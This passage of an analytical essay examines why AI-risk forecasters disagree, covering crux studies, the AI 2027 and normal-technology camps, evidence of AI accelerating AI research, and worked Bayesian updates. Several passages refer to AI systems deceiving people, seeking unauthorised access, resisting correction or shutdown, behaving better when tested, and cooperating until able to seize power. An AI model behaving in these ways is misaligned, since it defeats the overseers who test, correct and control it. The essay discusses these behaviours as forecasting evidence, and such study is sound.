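| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| METR doesn't find them by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

The expected distance afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or 0.466. The value of discrimination is therefore about 0.026, which is 5.35% of the original distance. The study's headline finding that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap by 2030 comes from this figure. Rosenberg and colleagues convert it to 1.2 percentage points by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps themselves, instead of the distances, gives 1.0 percentage point.

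If METR reported a positive finding, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, and the gap between their forecasts would grow to 30 points. Their forecasts would move closer together only if METR found nothing, because Yael's starts higher and would fall further than Blake's.

The 5% figure also depends on the compromise probability. With Blake's 15%, the question closes nearly 10% of the distance, while with Yael's 31.5% it very slightly widens it. So the expected benefit of settling this crux depends partly on which side is right about AI.

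Some version of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The worst crux for the typical pair, which would widen the gap between their forecasts by about 10%, was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. If the researchers did, the estimate of a concerned participant called Riley would fall from 30% to 15%. If they didn't, it would rise to 33.8%. The estimate of a sceptic called Claire wouldn't change in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the gap would most likely widen.

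If independent cruxes each closed 5.35% of the remaining distance between forecasters, about 13 would be needed to halve it. But many of the cruxes overlap, and nobody asked participants how they would respond to several surprises at once. Rosenberg and colleagues also observe that no single question was likely to remove most of a large disagreement, because people who agreed on the implications of such a question and roughly on its answer would already disagree less.

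These measures rely on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts when policymakers began paying attention. When asked how high the risk would be after two increasingly destructive AI disasters, the median concerned participant said 37% after ten minutes' thought, but the median was 17% after about an hour's. With only 11 people in each group, most of the ranking below the first few cruxes could be due to chance.

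### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, their summaries of the opposing side mostly matched what that side would have said. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own first argument, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

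Unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter more among AI experts in general than among the participants in the 2023 project, who had debated instrumental convergence for weeks and still disagreed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with many different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of the idea, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

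Much of the disagreement was about how bad things would get and when. The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered milder outcomes and a longer period.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
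| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in well-being below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale in the typical country. Adding these milder outcomes narrows the ratio far more than extending the deadline does. The near-agreement in the last row is therefore mostly agreement that AI could do great harm, and we can't infer from it whether the sceptics expect extinction later.

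Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use powerful AI widely. They gave such a decision a probability of about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

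Different priors probably best explain the remaining disagreement. The two groups started from different reference classes. Both said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether human extinction or human survival alongside smarter machines was the extraordinary claim. Since the project produced arguments but very few new facts, people with such different priors had little reason to converge.

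The concerned group also placed more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. It isn't clear that this causes the disagreement. One reader of the announcement objected that it is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Otherwise they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Nobody has tested whether they trust such arguments elsewhere, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise on an unrelated topic.

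Some of the cruxes were about whether other people would change their minds. Among the cruxes ending in 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of new evidence, not as something to copy. That is reasonable, but it means evidence counts for less when only the other side finds it convincing. One sceptic said he was indifferent to the alignment researchers because "they seem to think very differently to me".

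The organisers also noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, so these are only impressions.

### Newcomers and experts

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, whose very high estimates of AI risk contrast with Carlsmith's, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

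The survey asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
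| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the differences can't come from how high or low their priors were. The experts may have held firmer priors, or they may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Either would produce the same pattern. The evidence that experts lowered their estimates is very weak, since it comes from two people.

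Other limits also make the size of the shift hard to interpret. The speaker co-wrote the paper, the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the study had no comparison group. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous.

The event seems to have been far more persuasive than the eight-week project, but measuring in percentage points exaggerates the difference. The least familiar group moved on average from about 50% to 62%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The same factor would move the median sceptic from 0.12% to only 0.20%. So a newcomer who moved by twelve points and a sceptic who moved by less than a tenth of a point could have found the arguments equally strong.

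## Which future observations would separate the camps

Eight weeks of argument barely changed either side's views in the 2023 study, so the disagreement will probably last until events support one side. Most events won't, because both sides already expect them. An observation can separate the two sides only if they give it different probabilities in advance, it comes early enough to affect decisions, and they agree beforehand on what would count as seeing it and what it would mean.

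Even when the camps give different probabilities for an event, the outcome may do little to show which camp is right. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a no, which both groups think is much more likely, would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). The institute suggests looking for "red and green flags", which are improbable events that would change one side's views a lot. These are worth watching for, but forecasters can't rely on seeing one.

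The observations need to come early, because one that comes after AI has taken over AI research would settle the argument about dates too late for anyone to prepare. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend following several imperfect indicators in real time. The camps also need to agree on what an observation would mean, because otherwise each side can explain the result away. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

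### The camps in their own words

Two of the three camps set out their views together in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The *AI 2027* camp expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating dramatically once AI automates AI research. Its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper.

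*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts gradual change like that from electricity or the internet. It argues that strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast anyone can build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They say that if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

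Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu represent the third camp, which expects slower progress over decades. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. In their view, smart AI systems would likewise be one part of a larger change. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect that change to end in a great acceleration.

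At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the first two camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In their joint statement, they all expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 and that people will still do most jobs early that year.

They also all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 puts that forecast in doubt, if mathematics counts as science. But if both camps thought such a result equally unlikely, the likelihood ratio is one and the result doesn't favour either of them.

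### Why benchmark scores do this poorly

The joint statement predicts that AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, and that by 2027 or 2028 this could include every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Suppose one camp gives this prediction a 90% chance of coming true and the other gives it 80%. If it comes true, the odds shift towards the first camp by a factor of only 1.125. If it fails, they shift towards the second by a factor of two, but neither camp expects it to fail.

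The camps also disagree about what a high score means, so both could keep their forecast dates even if an AI got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent, so a superhuman score in software engineering doesn't imply that AI can replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but considers it smaller, and it treats some research benchmarks as important evidence about automating AI research.

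Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues find that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Everyday errands may be a better test. According to the joint statement, neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Failure by then would therefore provide little evidence, but success would provide more, because the *AI 2027* camp thinks AI will overcome such flaws within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. A fair test would need thousands of errands on real websites and a comparison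 with how often human agents make serious mistakes.

### Conditional trees and the expert panel

One way the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better questions is its conditional trees project. Experts start from a distant outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, and name a nearer event that would change their forecast. They then assume that this event has or hasn't happened and name the next one. The institute says the aim is a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk.

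Unlike a list of separate cruxes, a tree can show how events combine. In this invented example, the first event is AI doubling the pace of AI research, and the second is leading models seriously deceiving their developers.

| Research pace doubles? | Serious deception? | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 12% |
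| No | No | 45% | 4% |

The forecaster puts the overall risk at 10.6%. That estimate rises to 17.5% if the pace doubles. It then rises to 30% if serious deception follows, or falls to 5% if no serious deception follows. The forecaster could therefore become more worried after the pace doubles and still end up less worried than at the start.

The institute's other project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the expert forecasts of AGI around 2050. It surveys experts repeatedly, which leaves a dated record of what they expected before each result. Its forecasts put AI's time horizon at 80% success at three to four hours by the end of 2026, which gives an early test. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still eightfold, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to about five hours at 80%, which is ahead of the forecasts. If the recent trend continues, the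 eight-hour mark would then come in early 2027. That would favour the superforecasters' view of this trend, because their median date for that mark was the earliest.

### What each camp expects

| Observation | Fast automation | Slower progress | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Full automation slightly more likely than not in 2027 | 10–20% chance of a runaway software feedback loop within three years | Some acceleration, limited by outside bottlenecks |
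| Growth in computation slows | Better software can sustain rapid progress | Software gains probably fade | Real-world limits matter more than technical design |
| Productivity and employment | Gradual change until strong AGI, then very rapid change | Large effects once many parts of the economy have changed | Gradual change over decades |
| Misbehaviour | Continues, and controls fail as AI becomes superhuman | No comparable forecast | Continues, but other safeguards help to manage it |

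The figures in the first row come from a November 2026 conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published with a summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says they differ mainly in how strongly they believe in a software-only feedback loop. In such a loop, AI finds better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, which produces better AI. The loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it fades.

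### Whether AI speeds up AI research

How much AI speeds up AI development is the observation most likely to separate views about dates, and the evidence so far differs between companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

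The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, part of its apparent acceleration isn't real.

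In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computation and investment in its organisation.

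On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because the article uses the term for any AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a lot in these ways without measurably speeding up overall progress. People who haven't agreed on a definition can cite either statement as support for their own view.

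Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration more precisely, setting a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. The joint statement had predicted that partial automation would accelerate research, "but not dramatically so". A doubling across several companies would therefore surprise both groups, though *AI 2027* could explain it more easily.

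Cotra also calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training computation. If algorithms normally provide a share *a* of progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1+a}{a}$$

This is 3 if *a* is one half and 2.5 if *a* is two thirds, which matches her estimate. If research labour and computation for experiments matter equally and can replace each other fairly easily, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a factor of four to nine, which she raises to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

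Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but that agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Cotra's calculation is also relevant to Erdil's doubts. If labour and computation matter equally but a shortage of either strictly limits research, as in the harsher version of the economic formula, extra labour can't double the pace of algorithmic progress. An increase of 2.5 to 3 times would rule that version out if AI caused all of it. However, METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times, which would require algorithms to improve 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

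Researchers can also use the amount of code that companies produce to look for bottlenecks. A reader of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa gave the reasoning. Suppose a company's researchers spend half their time coding and the rest on work that AI can't speed up. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the useful code, because the researchers can at most double the time they spend on the other work. A much larger increase would mean either that the bottleneck is weaker or that much of the code is wasted.

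The evidence on research judgement is just as mixed. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Although the *TasteVal* tasks are open-ended, they end in a result researchers can measure, whereas the value of a new evaluation depends on what METR's staff need to learn. AI success at work like designing evaluations would therefore be stronger evidence against the slower camps than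 success on tasks like those in *TasteVal*.

RAND's trigger for reassessing long timelines is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Another doubling would pass 50%, but leading research may not be the same as substantially automating it. RAND's threshold would be more useful if the camps first agreed on how to measure the share of research that AI has automated.

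### If growth in computation slows

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what AI can achieve with a fixed supply of chips, so a slowdown in the growth of computing power would test their disagreement directly. By the growth figures Alexander used, algorithms account for a little under half of recent growth in effective compute. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, progress would at first fall to slightly less than half its current pace. It would then recover if there is a strong software feedback loop, or keep falling if algorithmic progress depends on ever larger experiments.

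No such slowdown had happened by late 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said in August that about a third of the computation coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's finding that Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in training computation is relevant, but computation was still growing. A company could run a smaller test by giving one research group a fixed amount of computation for a year and measuring how its algorithms improve. The result would be much more useful if Erdil and Kokotajlo published predictions first.

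### Productivity and employment

Economic statistics will probably show only late whether AI is a normal technology, because *AI 2027* also predicts that businesses will adopt AI gradually until strong AGI arrives. If productivity grows modestly and most people still have jobs in 2028, that fits both views.

The order of events is more informative. If AI research can accelerate on its own, we should see very capable AI inside AI companies before large changes in the rest of the economy. If AI progress needs many complementary changes, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, broad economic effects should come before or alongside superhuman AI. Unusually fast growth across many industries while AI research still needed human researchers would favour the slower camp.

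As of late 2026, AI has spread unevenly even within science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. The slower camps expect this kind of physical bottleneck, though the fast camp can reply that AI research happens mostly on computers.

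Total output is also a misleading measure for now. According to Dylan Patel, AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth in 2025, but building data centres adds to output even if nobody becomes more productive by using them. Statements of concern show how seriously the signatories take AI, but not how much it has changed productivity or employment. That includes the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates (discussed in Görgen 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*).

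### Serious misbehaviour in more capable models

Another deceptive or disobedient model wouldn't separate the camps, because both groups in the joint statement expect AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They disagree about what happens as AI becomes more capable. *AI 2027* predicts that safeguards other than alignment will eventually fail against superhuman AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such safeguards will help people manage the effects. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

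The most useful observation would be a trend across successive models. Researchers could give each model the same private tests, under the same safeguards, and record how often the models deceive people, seek unauthorised access or resist correction. A rate that rises with capability, despite serious efforts to lower it, would favour the worried side. A falling rate would be reassuring only if researchers could rule out that models recognise the tests and behave better during them.

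Events have only partly met the 2023 study's crux about whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. AI agents have shown some of the necessary skills in the real world, and METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but this doesn't establish that AI generally has all three abilities. Even evidence that it does would mainly show what AI can do, and people would still disagree about whether it is likely to do it.

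### Who has moved, and why

Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest public changes of mind in 2026. In 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If his probability of the 2030 forecast rose from, say, 15% to 60%, the new evidence must have multiplied his odds by 8.5.

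Patel cites the speed-up at Anthropic but emphasizes mathematics, where in three years AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research depends less on such abilities because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, which they can test. He thinks many advances come from persistence and connecting existing ideas.

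This argument treats a result in mathematics as evidence about AI research, so its strength depends on how similar the two fields are. A proof is either correct or not, while the value of an experiment may be clear only after an expensive training run. Erdil has long regarded success in mathematics as weak evidence about other skills, so he and Patel can see the same proofs and reasonably change their views by different amounts.

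In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models can't automate all office work, because they lack basic learning abilities.

Erdil has moved less. In November 2026 he gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and his median for full automation was 2040. That is about five years earlier than the date he gave in April 2025, though for a different milestone. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of four, whereas closing the gap between the median sceptic and the concerned group in the 2023 study would take about 208.

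People's reactions to METR's report depended on what they had expected. Mowshowitz updated only slightly because he had already expected rapid acceleration. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, much more important than the Hugging Face incident.

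### A worked update about dates

Suppose that by the end of 2027, independent assessors at two or more companies, using a method both camps accepted in advance, find that AI has tripled the pace of AI progress. Suppose also that the chance of this finding is 60% if superhuman AI is coming before 2029 and 10% if it isn't. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

Seeing the result multiplies the odds of superhuman AI before 2029 by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Not seeing it multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

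| Result by the end of 2027 | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI has tripled the pace | 60% | 86% |
| It hasn't | 10% | 31% |

Both forecasters would change their estimates a lot because they accept the same likelihoods. If the first forecaster instead thinks that research could triple in pace and then hit a bottleneck, the second likelihood might be 30%. The same finding would then raise their estimate only from 20% to 33%. The two sides should therefore agree on what a result means before they see it.

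Another possible observation is that superhuman AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. Illustrative probabilities for that outcome are 20% if the fast camp is right about how AI develops, 85% if the slower camp is right, and 97% if AI is a normal technology.

| View | One forecaster's starting weight | After a quiet 2030 | Another's starting weight | After a quiet 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | 50% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
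| Slower progress | 30% | 46% | 30% | 30% |
| Normal technology | 20% | 35% | 60% | 68% |

A quiet few years would be strong evidence against the fast camp but would hardly separate the other two, one of which expects decades of slower progress and the other a permanently normal technology. The likelihood ratio between those two is only 0.97/0.85, or about 1.14. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as whether AI can replace people across whole industries.

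### Evidence about timing and evidence about danger

An observation can make advanced AI seem much closer without making it seem more dangerous. Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of when it arrives. The risk of catastrophe this century is then 9%. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival by 2030 from 20% to 60% but leaves the chance by 2100 at 90%, the risk from AI that arrives by 2030 rises from 2% to 6%, while the risk for the century stays at 9%.

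The total risk over the century rises only if early arrival is more dangerous, for example because people have less time to prepare. If AI that arrives by 2030 carries a 20% risk and later AI a 10% risk, the same evidence raises the total risk from 11% to 15%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the two questions separately. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models from July 2026 was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, also gives separate estimates. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome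 if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Evidence of faster research mainly affects the first estimate, and evidence about how AI behaves mainly affects the second.

### A worked update about catastrophe

The next table starts from the final medians in the 2023 study, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The likelihoods are again illustrative. The first two rows are the possible results of the repeated misbehaviour tests, and the last two are different ways the years to 2030 could pass without an AI disaster. The rows are separate examples, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their ratios.

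| Observation by 2030 | Chance if AI will cause a catastrophe | Chance if it won't | Ratio | From 20% | From 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour increases with capability | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% | 0.60% |
| It doesn't increase | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% | 0.07% |
| No disaster, and no superhuman AI yet | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 19% | 0.12% |
| No disaster after years of widely used superhuman AI | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 7% | 0.04% |

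The sceptic would need three or four independent findings as strong as the one in the first row to reach the concerned group's original 20%. Repeating the test on similar models wouldn't produce independent findings, because the results would largely share the same causes.

How much a period without disaster should change a forecast depends on which AI systems exist at the time. If superhuman AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the absence of a disaster lowers the concerned forecaster's risk estimate by only about one percentage point, because even people who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it later. If people have used superhuman AI widely for several years without serious harm, the estimate falls by nearly two thirds. It doesn't fall further in this example because an AI that intended to seize power might cooperate until it was confident of succeeding.
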